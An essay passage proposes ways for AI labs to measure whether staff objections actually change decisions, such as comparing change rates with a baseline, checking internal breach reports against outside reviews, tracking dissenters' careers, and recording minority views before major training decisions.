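A lab can have an anonymous hotline, a lively Slack and embedded evaluators without dissent ever changing a decision. The simplest measure is how often leaders change a decision after staff object, but they might have changed some of those decisions anyway. Suppose staff formally object to 40 planned decisions in a year and leaders change 10 of them. If leaders also change 8 of 40 similar decisions that nobody objected to, the objections probably made a difference in about two cases. The kind of decision that changes also matters. A lab that postpones a release by a week after a complaint, but has never altered a strategic premise, is open to only the first two kinds of dissent.

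A lab can test its channel for reporting broken rules by comparing what staff reported with what outsiders find. Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review of its compliance about once a year. If the reviewers found ten breaches and staff had already reported four of them, that would suggest staff report roughly 40% of breaches. The comparison would also help to explain a year without any reports, which could mean that the company had followed all its rules or that nobody trusted the channel.

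Newcomers learn more from what happens to dissenters than from any written policy. A lab could identify everyone who had put a serious objection to its strategy in writing, then compare their promotions, pay and departures over the next two years with those of colleagues at the same level with similar performance ratings. It would also need to check the ratings themselves, because a manager who resents an objection may lower the dissenter's rating, and OpenAI's policy excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. The people most willing to object may also have the safest jobs, so if even they fell behind, the lab's effort to keep dissent alive would clearly be failing.

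Before a major decision, such as whether to train a much larger model, a lab could ask each person involved to write down privately what they recommend, how confident they are in the main premises and what would change their mind. They would do this before hearing what the chief executive thinks. The lab would keep the minority's reasons alongside the decision, as courts do with dissenting opinions, and show them to new staff together with the official strategy. A year later, it could check which forecasts had come true and whether people who joined after the decision could explain the strongest objection to it.
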